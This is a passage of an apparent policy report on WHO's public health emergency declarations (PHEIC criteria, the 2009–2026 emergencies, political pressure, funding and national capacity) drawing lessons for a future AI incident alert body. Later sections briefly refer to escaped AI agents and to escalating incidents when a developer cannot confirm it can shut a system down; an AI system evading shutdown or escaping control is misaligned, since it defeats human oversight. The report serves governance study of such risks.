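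Under Article 15, the Director-General may extend the recommendations beyond their initial three months, for up to three months at a time, but not beyond the second World Health Assembly after the declaration. On a plain reading, WHO's COVID-19 recommendations should have ended in May 2021, but WHO was still renewing them in January 2023. It confirmed after each committee meeting that the emergency was continuing, and it may have treated each confirmation as restarting the time limit. For long-lasting risks, the IHR provide for standing recommendations, on which a separate Review Committee advises.

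A PHEIC ends in much the same way as it begins. The Director-General consults the affected states and the committee, then decides whether the event still meets the definition. An affected state may propose ending it. The Director-General can issue further temporary recommendations after the emergency ends, to stop the disease from returning.

### The emergencies so far

WHO first used the procedure in April 2009, for a new strain of H1N1 influenza. The committee met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. WHO has now declared nine emergencies.

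| Emergency | Declared | Ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 | 15 months |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Still in force in 2025 | More than 11 years |
| Ebola in West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 | Nearly 20 months |
| Zika | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 | 9½ months |
| Ebola in eastern Congo | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 | 11 months |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | 3 years 3 months |
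| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | 9½ months |
| Mpox, a different strain | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | Nearly 13 months |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus) | 17 May 2026 | Still in force in November 2026 | 6 months so far |

These emergencies have little in common beyond the legal label. WHO declared an emergency over polio in 2014, when the disease was rare, because the virus was returning to countries that had eliminated it. Zika usually causes mild illness, and the 2016 declaration formally concerned clusters of babies born with small heads and of other neurological disorders, which doctors suspected the virus had caused.

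WHO also convened committees on three events that never became emergencies:

- Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease. The committee met ten times between 2013 and 2015.
- Yellow fever in Angola and Congo in 2016.
- Ebola in Congo's Équateur province in 2018.

Some emergencies in the table also did not qualify at first. The committee on Ebola in eastern Congo decided against a declaration three times before July 2019.

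### How consistently committees apply the test

MERS seems to fit the definition of a PHEIC. The virus had reached about 25 countries by 2015, and one infected traveller had started an outbreak of more than 180 cases in South Korea. The committee advised against declaring an emergency mainly because the virus was not spreading continuously between people outside hospitals, although the definition does not require such spread.

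The eastern Congo outbreak raises the same doubt. In June 2019 infected members of a family crossed into Uganda, spreading the disease internationally. The committee called the outbreak an emergency for Congo and the region but said it did not meet all the criteria for an international emergency. Its acting chair said members saw little to gain from a declaration and feared that other countries would respond with restrictions that damaged Congo's economy. Critics could fairly say that the committee weighed the consequences of the label instead of asking whether it applied. The committee could answer that Article 12 requires the Director-General to consider interference with international traffic.

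*The when is less important than the what* (Fan, Cash and colleagues, 2023) argues that committees have been inconsistent and unclear in applying the criteria, citing an analysis of 66 committee statements on nine events. *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2020), a post on the international law blog *Opinio Juris*, argues that WHO failed to interpret and apply its own legal criteria properly for COVID-19. Medical Brief reports that scholars have accused committees of relying on "irrelevant considerations" and of delaying declarations when events already met the criteria.

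*How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* identifies themes in 101 committee statements. Person-to-person spread and the need for more information are themes for both H1N1 and MERS, while "extraordinary event" is a theme for H1N1 but not for MERS. The IHR do not define "extraordinary", so a committee that does not want a declaration can decide that an event isn't extraordinary without breaking any rule.

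Some of the inconsistency comes from the definition. Almost any serious outbreak near a border poses a risk to a neighbouring country and might need a coordinated response. If committees applied the definition literally, WHO would have to declare emergencies several times a year, and governments would probably start to ignore the declarations. Committees therefore need a further criterion, but they rarely state it.

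### The complaint about a yes-or-no alarm

WHO would not need another filter if it could issue a lower-level alert. According to Medical Brief, when the 15-member COVID-19 committee first met on 22 January 2020, there were 309 cases and six deaths in mainland China and five confirmed cases in four other countries. The members could only advise for or against declaring an emergency, and they were divided. In their statement, they asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

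Fan and colleagues suggest rating outbreaks on a scale with several levels, like those used for hurricanes and earthquakes. They object that the current system labels an outbreak "as something to either ignore or panic over". Their scale would take account of how a disease spreads, whether people can pass it on before they have symptoms, and how uncertain the evidence is. A rising score could release money or prompt governments to declare emergencies at home. But an outbreak is harder to rate than a hurricane, because meteorologists can measure wind speed, whereas health officials often don't know in the first weeks how many people are infected. Governments may also treat a middle level as a reason to wait for the top one before acting.

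During the negotiations of 2022 to 2024, states rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" below a PHEIC and instead created a level above it, the pandemic emergency. The committee that met in January 2020 had wanted a way to warn the world before it was sure of a PHEIC, and the new level does not provide one.

Whenever the Director-General declares a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), he must consider whether it is also a pandemic emergency, the higher level of alert. A pandemic emergency is caused by a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also require rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society. A chemical disaster could therefore be a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency.

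The new level, the pandemic emergency, adds few legal duties within the IHR because most of its duties already apply in a PHEIC. It mainly gives the Director-General a stronger term to use. It has no legal force for states that rejected the 2024 amendments, such as the United States. The flowchart for AI incidents by Gomez and colleagues does include a middle level, the alert.

### The Ebola declaration of May 2026

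Tedros declared the Bundibugyo outbreak a PHEIC early on Sunday 17 May 2026, although some accounts give 16 May. At a briefing three days later (WHO, 2026), he confirmed that this was the first time a Director-General had declared a PHEIC before an Emergency Committee met. He said he had consulted the health ministers of Congo and Uganda and judged that the situation needed urgent action.

WHO cited the second paragraph of Article 12 as the legal basis. Under that paragraph, once the affected states agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General consults the committee about recommendations. But the fourth paragraph requires the Director-General to consider the committee's advice when deciding whether an event is an emergency, and the committee had not yet given any on 17 May. The wording leaves room for an objection, though it would have had little practical effect. The committee,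 chaired by Lucille Blumberg of the University of Pretoria, met on 19 May and agreed that the outbreak was a PHEIC and not a pandemic emergency.

WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives reasons for each part of the definition. The event was extraordinary because Congo had reported eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which pointed to a much larger outbreak. WHO also cited the deaths of health workers, fighting, population movement and the lack of an approved vaccine or treatment. The disease had already spread internationally, because two travellers from Congo with no apparent link had tested positive in Kampala, Uganda's capital, within 24 hours. Countries needed to work together to find out how far it had spread and to scale up the response.

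The haste led to one error. The first version of the statement included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, Congo's capital, but a further test was negative and WHO corrected the text the same day. The decision did not depend on that case.

Tedros gained only two days by not waiting for the committee, but the precedent may matter more. In 2019, when he accepted the committee's view that Ebola in eastern Congo was not an emergency, he could cite its advice as his reason for not declaring one. After 2026 it is harder to argue that a Director-General needs that advice before declaring an emergency, at least when the affected governments agree.

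On 22 May, Tedros issued temporary recommendations, which WHO published in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). They divided states by risk:

- Congo and Uganda, which had cases, should report new ones to WHO every day, investigate each alert within 24 hours, follow the contacts of patients for 21 days and screen travellers on departure. WHO also reminded them that GeneXpert, the machine on which the laboratory in Bunia had relied, could not detect this virus.
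- Neighbouring countries should prepare laboratories and response teams and treat a single suspected case as a health emergency.
- All other countries should be ready to detect infected travellers and give the public accurate information.

WHO also asked every state to report quarterly on how it was carrying out the advice.

When the committee met again on 18 August, Uganda had detected no new cases since 16 July. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that members praised Uganda's rapid control of the disease but considered the continuing growth of the epidemic in Congo to be of "grave concern". Congo was now the only country in the highest-risk group.

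The updated recommendations, which allAfrica (2026) reproduced, mark each item as new, modified or extended. In several new items, WHO asked Congo to let foreign responders enter and leave the country smoothly, to clear imported supplies through customs faster, and to put all the organisations involved under a single national plan. It also asked officials to investigate every death outside a treatment centre, partly to learn why families were reluctant to accept safe burials. Three months into the emergency, Congo apparently still had trouble getting people and supplies where they were needed.

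A third meeting took place on 17 November. By that day Congo had confirmed 11,613 cases, including 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Of the 720 deaths reported in the previous three weeks, 452 had occurred outside treatment centres. Kenya and Nigeria had also had cases, but both had begun the 42 days without new infections that must pass before an outbreak is declared over. Tedros confirmed on 18 November that the PHEIC was continuing. On 27 November WHO (2026) announced updated recommendations, including calls for better security and faster research.

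The published dates leave short gaps between the sets of recommendations. The first set was due to expire on 22 August, and WHO published the second on 24 August. The third appeared three days after the second would have expired, counting from the second's publication date. The Director-General may have extended the earlier recommendations in the meantime. Because the recommendations are not binding, a lapse of a few days would have changed little in Congo.

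### What a declaration brings

A declaration first draws attention to the emergency. In *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*, Jee (2020), a member of that committee, writes that one purpose of the COVID-19 declaration was to alarm countries with weak health systems so that they would prepare promptly, and to give WHO a framework for supporting them. Four days after the declaration, WHO proposed a response plan that included faster research on the disease.

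A declaration lets WHO pass on what the affected government has told it. Since the 2024 amendments, it also triggers duties concerning medicines and vaccines. During a PHEIC, WHO must assess what countries need, publish the assessment and help to remove barriers to supply. If a state requests a manufacturer's technical file on a product and the manufacturer consents, WHO must share the file within 30 days of the request, so that the state's regulator can approve the product sooner. These duties fall mostly on WHO, which cannot order a company to sell doses to a poor country.

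A declaration may bring in money, but usually little of it comes automatically. At the 20 May briefing, Tedros released another $3.4 million from WHO's contingency fund, bringing the total for the outbreak to $3.9 million. By then Congo had almost 600 suspected cases. The IHR do not set an amount that governments must contribute.

A PHEIC also triggers action by other organisations. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which supports an effort to develop tests, treatments and vaccines within 100 days of a new threat, started counting the 100 days on the day of the Ebola declaration (IPPS's *Day Zero* (2026)). The hundredth day was 25 August. In its August recommendations, WHO noted that clinical trials were under way but that no vaccine or treatment had yet been approved.

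Some national laws also refer to a PHEIC. For example, quarantine rules that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued in 2017 defined a public health emergency to include any communicable disease event that WHO's Director-General had declared a PHEIC. In most countries, however, the government must make its own declaration before it can use emergency powers, which is why WHO recommended in May 2026 that affected states declare the epidemic an emergency under their own laws.

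The effect of a declaration is hard to measure. According to Medical Brief, the resources and attention that followed an earlier Ebola declaration led to a major reduction in cases. In 2026 confirmed cases in Congo rose from 51 on 20 May to more than 11,000 in November. Uganda stopped the spread in two months under the same declaration, but it had far fewer cases and did not face the fighting that WHO calls the greatest obstacle in Congo. Neither country's result shows what would have happened without a declaration.

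### Whether states follow the advice on travel

Committees have advised against travel and trade restrictions in successive emergencies. In its statement of 17 May 2026, WHO said that no country outside the region should close its borders or restrict travel and trade, because such measures "have no basis in science" and push travellers towards unmonitored crossings. In its milder formal recommendations five days later, WHO did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry "at the time", which left room for a change, and it asked governments to report any travel measures they adopted.

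Governments may legally go further than WHO recommends. Article 43 allows additional measures that achieve the same or better protection. These must be based on scientific evidence, or on the available information where evidence is insufficient, and must not restrict traffic more than reasonable alternatives would. A state that refuses entry to travellers, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must generally explain its reasons to WHO within 48 hours and must review the measure within three months. WHO may ask the state to reconsider but cannot overturn the measure. An affected state may ask for talks, which the Director-General can now help to arrange.

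During COVID-19, most governments ignored the original advice. The committee did not recommend any travel or trade restrictions when it met on 30 January 2020. From 2 February, the United States barred entry to most foreigners who had recently been in China. By 27 February, 38 countries had told WHO about measures that significantly interfered with international traffic, and others may not have reported theirs. By 20 April, the UN's tourism agency found restrictions at all 217 destinations it monitored. Opinio Juris had already noted that states did not comply with the recommendations in earlier emergencies.

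These figures show that WHO's advice did not stop governments from restricting travel, but they do not show that every restriction broke the rules. WHO's advice also changed as the pandemic developed, so a border closure in April is weaker evidence of defiance than one in early February. It is also unclear whether the original advice was right for this virus. New Zealand closed its border early, kept infections very low and had few deaths until most people had been vaccinated. Isolation and geography helped, and few countries could have copied it. But after COVID-19, governments may doubt WHO the next time it advises keeping borders open, even for a disease such as Ebola, which people do not pass on before they have symptoms.

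### Africa's own alarm

WHO is no longer the only body that can declare an international health emergency. On 13 August 2024, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, declared a "public health emergency of continental security" over mpox, which was spreading in more than a dozen African countries. WHO declared its own emergency the next day.

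African governments had reasons to want their own way to declare health emergencies. WHO had been slow to act on Ebola in West Africa, and rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines. In 2022, the African Union gave its health agency the power to declare continental emergencies. *From PHEIC to PHECs*, a 2026 article, calls this a pivotal development for the continent and notes that the composition and reasoning of WHO's committees have often been criticized.

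The African procedure is vaguer than WHO's. The agency's statute allows a declaration in close consultation with the affected states, but it doesn't define the emergency, set criteria or name the person who decides. In 2024 a group of about 20 advisers had to define the emergency, and they described it as a significant event that threatens other countries and needs immediate action across the continent. They also drew up criteria in nine areas, including the severity of the disease, the supply of health products, and public fear. The next group of advisers could choose different criteria.

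The African declaration may have pushed WHO to act, but Tedros had already announced on 7 August that he would convene an Emergency Committee. The two organisations then worked together, and in September they published a joint response plan with one budget.

Global Strategy Lab's *Who Has the Power to Declare a Global Health Emergency?* introduces an essay by the legal scholar Roojin Habibi, who sees the African power to declare emergencies as a legitimate response to years of neglect. But she warns that competing declarations can confuse governments, and that neither organisation has enough money to deliver vaccines and staff on its own. Habibi also sat on the expert committee that reviewed proposed amendments to the IHR, some of which would have let WHO declare regional emergencies. The committee questioned the need for this change because WHO had already used its global power for outbreaks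 largely confined to one region. States did not adopt it.

A 2022 EU law gave the European Commission a similar power to recognise a health emergency at EU level. Africa CDC had declared an emergency before WHO did in 2024, but in May 2026 WHO declared the Ebola emergency while Africa CDC was still asking its advisers whether to declare one for the continent.

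## Political pressure and the independence of the body that raises the alarm

Governments choose WHO's Director-General, pay much of its budget and decide whether its experts may enter their countries. The same governments may lose trade and tourists when the Director-General declares an emergency. Drug companies also have an interest, because an emergency declaration can increase vaccine sales. Critics have alleged improper pressure in several WHO decisions since 2009, but the strength of the evidence varies greatly between them.

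### How outsiders can influence WHO

WHO's Constitution forbids the Director-General and staff to take instructions from any government, but governments choose the Director-General. According to KEI's *WHO Director-General elections*, WHO's 34-member Executive Board shortlists up to five candidates and nominates up to three. The World Health Assembly then chooses among them, with one vote for each country. Regional blocs can strongly influence the vote. Devex's *What we know as WHO heads into historic election* reports that Tedros had the backing of the 55-member African Union and a group of 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific states before the 2017 vote.

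On 29 October 2026, WHO announced seven candidates for its next director-general, nominated by Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Belgium, Spain, Indonesia, China and Botswana, according to Qazinform's *WHO names candidates for director-general*. Two of them, Hanan Balkhy and Hans Kluge, run WHO regional offices. If an outbreak begins in their regions before the vote in May 2027, they will have to press governments for information while seeking their support.

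WHO is funded by dues, which it can spend as it sees fit, and by gifts, which donors usually earmark for particular programmes. According to WHO, only 6.6 per cent of the gifts in 2022–2023 came without conditions. Dues covered 16 per cent of the core budget at the start of the decade. They make up 40 per cent of the $4.2 billion budget for 2026–2027 and are planned to reach 50 per cent by 2030, according to Health Policy Watch's *Nations approve WHO membership fee increase as US exit squeezes budget*. That budget excludes emergency appeals, so WHO must still ask donors for money when an outbreak grows.

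Donors can influence WHO without threatening it, because the programmes they like have staff and equipment and others do without. Governments can also exert influence by paying their dues late. Unpaid dues totalled nearly $360 million at the end of 2025, according to allAfrica.

WHO needs the affected government's permission to work in the country, so its staff have a reason to avoid offending officials there. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether this affects a decision, because Emergency Committees meet in private.

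### H1N1 influenza, 2009

In 2009 WHO used a six-phase scale for influenza pandemics, separate from the declaration of a PHEIC. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, announced phase 6, a full pandemic, on 11 June. Some governments had signed contracts that committed them to buy vaccine once WHO declared that phase. The pandemic was much milder than experts had feared, and a year later governments were trying to get out of their contracts.

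*WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), an investigation for the British Medical Journal and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, reported that three scientists who wrote parts of WHO's 2004 guidance on vaccines and antiviral drugs had received money from companies that made such products. Fred Hayden, who wrote the advice on stockpiling antivirals, confirmed that Roche, the maker of Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time. The scientists said that WHO had required them to declare their interests. WHO did not publish the declarations, and Chan's office refused to release them.

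WHO also kept the names of its 16 Emergency Committee members secret, except for the chair's. Cohen and Carter identified three others. One of them, Arnold Monto, had received $3,000 in speaker's fees in 2009 from GlaxoSmithKline, which made influenza drugs and vaccines.

Some critics went further and claimed that WHO had declared a pandemic to enrich vaccine manufacturers. CIDRAP News' *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* (2010) reports that a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly called the response an "unjustified scare" and questioned whether drug companies had influenced it. The article also quotes the American epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, who objected that nobody had shown that any adviser acted improperly. Mara (2010), in *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*, quotes Chan's reply that commercial interests had not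 entered her decision-making "for one second".

A review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, had free access to WHO's internal documents and interviewed staff, advisers and company representatives. Its report, WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced or tried to influence WHO's decisions. It also found that WHO had waited to declare phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that WHO was hurrying to trigger vaccine contracts.

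The review had its own independence problem. Cohen and Carter pointed out that 13 of its 29 members, including the chair of the H1N1 committee, were on the roster from which WHO draws Emergency Committees. Two members withdrew because of their links to WHO's response, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO pandemic review wraps up second meeting*.

Fineberg's committee did criticize WHO, however. Five members of the Emergency Committee and one adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest. WHO judged that none was serious enough to exclude anyone, but it published the declarations only after the pandemic ended. WHO had also consulted only some of the members before moving from phase 4 to phase 5. And it had quietly altered web pages that described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", which made people suspect that it had changed the definition to fit a mild virus.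 The review concluded that secrecy meant to protect the experts from pressure had made the public more suspicious of them.

### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

The best evidence of political considerations comes from internal WHO documents that the Associated Press obtained in 2015. On 4 June 2014, two months before WHO declared the Ebola epidemic a global emergency, a WHO scientist told Sylvie Briand, who headed the department for epidemic diseases, that senior staff in Africa had proposed such a declaration. Briand replied the next day that a declaration would not help control the epidemic and might harm the countries involved. On 10 June she and other officials warned Chan in a memo that a declaration, or even a meeting of an Emergency Committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act", according to CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*.

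WHO staff also worried about the countries' economies and about the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, which Saudi Arabia might have closed to travellers from Guinea. Another WHO expert wrote that Guinean officials were reporting only confirmed cases to reassure foreign mine workers. A Guinean government spokesman denied that officials had ever tried to hide the scale of the outbreak.

A WHO spokeswoman rejected the charge, saying that "political considerations did not play a role" and that people had misread the documents, as CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration* reports. WHO argued that people constantly crossed the borders between the first three affected countries, so the disease became a wider threat only in July, when a sick passenger flew from Liberia to Nigeria. Christopher Stokes, the head of Médecins Sans Frontières, found it strange not to call an epidemic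 in three countries international. The IHR definition supports him, because it requires only a risk to other states. Briand also defended the delay on economic grounds, saying that for a developing country a declaration was like signing a "death warrant".

The documents show that senior officials advised against a declaration partly because of how governments would react. They do not show that any government asked for a delay, or why Chan waited. The memo advised against even convening a committee of outside experts, which might have disagreed with WHO's staff.

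### Ebola in Congo, 2018–2019

No comparable documents have emerged about Ebola in eastern Congo. The Emergency Committee was open about its concern for Congo's economy. Such a concern can influence a committee without anyone pressuring it, so the committee's three refusals do not show that the Congolese government interfered.

When Tedros did declare the emergency in July, he faced the opposite accusation. Congo's health ministry said it hoped the decision had not resulted from pressure by groups that wanted to raise money for humanitarian organisations. WHO had complained in June that it had received less than half of the $98 million it needed, so it too had a financial reason to want more attention. The ministry offered no proof, and the change had a good medical explanation. Days earlier, doctors had confirmed a case in Goma, a city of more than a million people on the Rwandan border.

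### COVID-19, January 2020

China had more power over WHO's work in January 2020 than Guinea had in 2014, because WHO depended on China for nearly everything it knew about the new virus. In early January, WHO officials complained in private that China was sharing too little information, according to recordings that the Associated Press published in June 2020. In public, WHO praised China's openness. Tedros met President Xi in Beijing on 28 January, two days before he declared the emergency.

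The accusations go beyond this evidence. According to Arab News' *Fifth candidate enter race to lead WHO as nominations close*, President Trump accused WHO of mishandling the pandemic, which WHO denies. The German magazine Der Spiegel reported in May 2020 that, according to German intelligence, Xi had telephoned Tedros on 21 January and asked him to delay a global warning. WHO called the report untrue and said the two men had never spoken by telephone. Nobody has published evidence of the call.

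The committee's disagreement on 22 and 23 January can also be explained without political pressure. Its chair, Didier Houssin, said members were split almost evenly, and cited the small number of cases outside China and China's efforts to contain the outbreak. Health Policy Watch's *Laws Governing Global Health Emergencies Need Reform, Experts Say* attributes the delay to early uncertainty about the scale of the crisis, and reports that Tedros later wished for a "yellow light" between no alarm and a full one.

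The committee depended on the Chinese government's account of its own outbreak. Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, said at an event that the drafters of the IHR had assumed governments would be transparent and act in good faith. A government that withholds facts can influence an honest committee without contacting any of its members.

### Mpox, July 2022

In June 2022, Tedros followed his committee's advice that the spread of mpox was not a global emergency. A month later, he declared an emergency against the advice of most of the committee's members. By then, countries had reported more than 16,000 cases but only five deaths. Tedros said the disease was spreading quickly in ways scientists did not understand well.

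WHO declared mpox an emergency only after it reached rich countries, though it had been killing people in Africa for years, and some critics objected. That order of events is not evidence that rich governments asked for the declaration, and the IHR test concerns international spread. WHO published the committee's arguments for and against a declaration, so readers could see what the Director-General had rejected. Opponents had pointed out, for example, that the disease was mostly mild and that a declaration might stigmatise gay men, who made up most of the patients.

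Tedros had also won his second and final term two months earlier, so he no longer needed governments' votes. That may have made it easier for him to overrule the committee, but Chan was in her final term too when WHO delayed declaring an emergency over Ebola in 2014.

### Reforms to protect WHO's judgement

Disclosure has improved most since 2009. WHO publishes the names of Emergency Committee members, and its page on the *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee* now lists the members' interests. Fan and colleagues were therefore wrong to write in 2023 that the members were secret, but the discussions are still private. Fineberg's committee accepted this privacy because the Director-General needs candid advice, but thought it made openness about how experts are chosen more important. It wanted WHO to publish the backgrounds of proposed experts and invite public comment during a probationary period.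 It also wanted an ethics officer and clear rules on which interests disqualify an expert.

Barbara Mintzes, a specialist in drug promotion at the University of British Columbia, told Cohen and Carter that she wanted a stricter rule, under which committees could consult experts with industry links but not let them take part in decisions. Osterholm answered such criticism by saying that few people had studied antivirals for influenza, so excluding those with company ties would "exclude the universe of expertise".

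Fixed triggers, such as the epidemic scale that Fan and colleagues propose, would leave less room for politics, because officials would have to explain any departure from them. But WHO had already tried something close to a fixed trigger in 2009. Phase 6 depended only on how far influenza had spread, not on how ill it made people, so a mild virus met the criteria and triggered the vaccine contracts. Fineberg's committee recommended measuring severity separately and simplifying the phases. A scale also would not have helped much in Guinea, where officials controlled the case numbers.

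The Independent Panel on COVID-19 recommended that member states' dues cover two-thirds of WHO's core budget and that the Director-General serve a single seven-year term. States chose a lower target of 50 per cent for dues, and WHO still allows one reappointment. The 2014 delay in declaring the Ebola emergency suggests that a single term would help less than its supporters hope, since a Director-General who cannot stand again still needs governments' money and permission.

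### What an AI alerting body would face

An international body that issued alerts about AI emergencies would face the same kinds of pressure, but more concentrated. Most leading developers are in the United States and China, so two governments could withhold both money and access. The US government has already restricted what its own testing centre may publish.

Members of an AI alert body could pay dues set by a formula, with a cap on any one state's share and a ban on earmarked gifts for the alert service. That would protect the body from subtle pressure, such as a donor funding research on deepfakes but not on escaped AI agents. It would not stop a large state from paying late or leaving, as the United States did with WHO, but a reserve covering a year or two of costs would give the body time to adjust.

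AI developers could also help fund the body that raises the alarm. The Council of Europe committee suggested a public fund for independent research and expert advice, to which drug companies might contribute. A compulsory levy on AI companies would be safer than donations, because a company that disliked an alert could not stop paying. But if the levy depended on companies' revenue, the body would lose income whenever an alert hurt their sales.

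Better funding does not solve the problem of relying on developers for data, and fixed triggers could make it worse. If a rule required an alert after a certain number of confirmed intrusions, a company could investigate slowly and confirm few of them, much as WHO's expert accused Guinea of doing with Ebola cases. One trigger proposed by Gomez and colleagues avoids this by escalating an incident when a developer cannot confirm that it can shut a system down, so a company's silence leads to escalation. A body that used such a rule would need to check the company's assurances, at least sometimes, against logs from victims or cloud providers.

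The body that raises the alarm should also choose its own investigators and decide what they examine. For the outside analysis of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI itself chose the investigators and decided what they examined. WHO's review of its response to H1N1 had a broader scope and full access to documents, but critics still doubted the review's independence because many of its members came from WHO's own roster.

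Few people understand the most advanced AI models, and many of them have worked for the companies that build them. Their financial interests can be much larger than a speaker's fee, since an employee's shares can be worth more than a career's salary. In 2009 critics feared that paid experts would exaggerate a threat because an alarm triggered sales. In AI, an expert who owned shares in the company at fault would have a reason to play down an incident, while an expert from a rival might gain from an alert. A general declaration of "industry ties" would not show this difference, so members should declare which companies they have interests in, and they should not vote when an incident involves one of those companies or a direct competitor.

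Mintzes's rule would suit this case well. The developer's engineers could explain what happened and answer questions, but independent members would decide. Osterholm's objection would be strongest in technical incidents, when the independent members might not know enough to challenge the engineers. Academic researchers and staff of national testing institutes could help. However, they may depend on companies for access to models, and their governments may also have a view.

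WHO's 2022 mpox statement is the best model for publishing a decision made in a closed meeting. An AI committee could name its members and publish the vote and the arguments on each side, while withholding details that would help attackers repeat the incident. David Salisbury, who chaired WHO's vaccine advisory group in 2009, drew a similar distinction when he told Cohen and Carter that secrecy was justified for bioterrorism but not for pandemic influenza.

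When WHO's staff advised Chan against convening the Ebola committee in 2014, nobody else had the power to convene it. An AI body could let a fixed number of member states, or a third of the experts on a standing committee, call a meeting without the director's consent. The director could still decide against an alert, but would have to give reasons in public. Small states might call too many meetings, but an unnecessary meeting does far less harm than an unnecessary alert. The rule would also help a director under pressure from a powerful host government, who could truthfully say that others had decided to meet.

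## Unequal national capacity, and expert teams sent to help

An emergency committee can only weigh evidence that somebody has collected, and many countries have trouble collecting it. The International Health Regulations (IHR) therefore require every state party to build core capacities, a minimum set of abilities for finding and containing outbreaks. A state that cannot cope alone can ask WHO for a team of experts. Few countries have comparable abilities for AI. The closest anyone has come to sending a team was in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI let three outside researchers work at its offices to study the Hugging Face break-in.

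### What every state must be able to do

Annex 1 of the IHR describes core capacities at three levels. Health workers in towns and villages must be able to notice more illness or death than normal for the time and place, report it immediately and start basic control measures. District or provincial officials must be able to confirm these reports and pass urgent ones to national authorities. National authorities must be able to assess them and send specialists, laboratory support and supplies at any hour. The annex also lists what major airports, ports and land crossings need, such as somewhere to isolate a sick traveller. The 2024 amendments added new tasks, including getting health products to people who need them and countering false information.

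A country with a good national laboratory can still fail to detect a disease locally, as Congo did in 2026 when its provincial laboratory in Bunia missed Ebola.

States had until June 2012, five years after the rules took effect, to build these capacities. By then, only about one in five had told WHO that they had done so. The IHR allowed a two-year extension and, in exceptional cases, another two years. By November 2014, 64 states had reported meeting the requirements, 81 had asked for more time and 48 had told WHO nothing. When the last extensions ran out in 2016, many countries were still far short of the requirements.

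Chad and Germany had the same deadline for meeting the standard. Under Article 44, states must help one another build capacity only "to the extent possible", so poor countries had to meet it even though no one was required to pay for the work.

### How WHO measures capacity

Each state must report on its capacities every year under Article 54. WHO's *IHR States Parties Self-Assessment Annual Reporting* describes the current form, which covers 15 capacities, such as laboratories, surveillance and emergency management. Officials rate their country on a five-level scale for each indicator, and WHO converts the levels into percentages. Level 1 counts as 20 per cent and level 3 as 60, so a score of 60 per cent is only the middle of the scale.

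Nearly every state files the form. In a February 2026 progress review, WHO counted 195 reports. *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites a slightly lower figure, 191 of 197 states, from WHO's report to the May 2026 World Health Assembly.

The world average has stayed near 65 per cent in recent years. Africa's average is about 50 per cent and Europe's is above 70. High-income countries mostly rate themselves at levels 4 and 5, and low-income countries at levels 2 and 3. In WHO's Western Pacific region the average rose from 68 per cent in 2021 to 72 per cent in 2022, then fell to 66 per cent in 2023. Laboratories and surveillance systems rarely get that much worse in a year across a whole region. The end of pandemic funding may explain some of the fall, but officials may also have scored their countries more strictly.

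The yearly totals don't show which capacities are improving. Ramakrishnan, who writes for Third World Network, complains that WHO told the 2026 Assembly how many states had reported but gave no trends for individual capacities. Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, made the same complaint in a statement to the Assembly and asked where the international money had gone.

Since 2016 states have also been able to invite a Joint External Evaluation. Officials first score their own country in 19 areas. A team of foreign experts then visits for about a week, questions them, looks at laboratories and emergency centres, and agrees final scores with them. More than 100 countries have done this at least once. WHO's February review lists twenty completed evaluations, evidently from a recent period only.

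Studies comparing the two measures have generally found that governments score themselves higher than the visitors do. Exaggeration may not explain all of the difference, because the two forms ask for different information and a country may fill them in years apart. Still, the difference suggests that a self-reported 80 per cent deserves some doubt. The external scores have weaknesses too, since the host government chooses whether and when to invite the team and has to agree to the result. The National reports that in May 2026 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, whose co-chairs want a view of preparedness "from outside the system", made independent monitoring one of its three priorities.

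### Whether the scores predicted COVID-19 outcomes

The scores at first seemed to predict poorly how countries would fare in the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2019, the Global Health Security Index, which American research institutes compile from published information, ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both then had some of the highest death rates among rich countries.

The largest early study, published in the Lancet in 2022 by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, covered 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. After adjusting for factors such as age, it found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and rates of infection or of death among the infected. Trust in government and in other people was more strongly linked to lower infection rates.

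A 2023 study in BMJ Global Health, led by Jorge Ledesma, reached a more favourable result. The researchers compared excess deaths (deaths above the normal number), because poor countries had recorded only some of their COVID-19 deaths, and adjusted for age. Countries with higher index scores then had somewhat lower mortality, although the United States still did much worse than expected from its score.

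The two studies measured different outcomes over different periods, and neither can show that better laboratories saved lives. Capacity probably helps governments that use it, but no score had measured the quality of their decisions about how to use it. Although the United States had excellent laboratories in February 2020, its health agency sent out a faulty test and was slow to let others supply one.

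### The money for weaker countries

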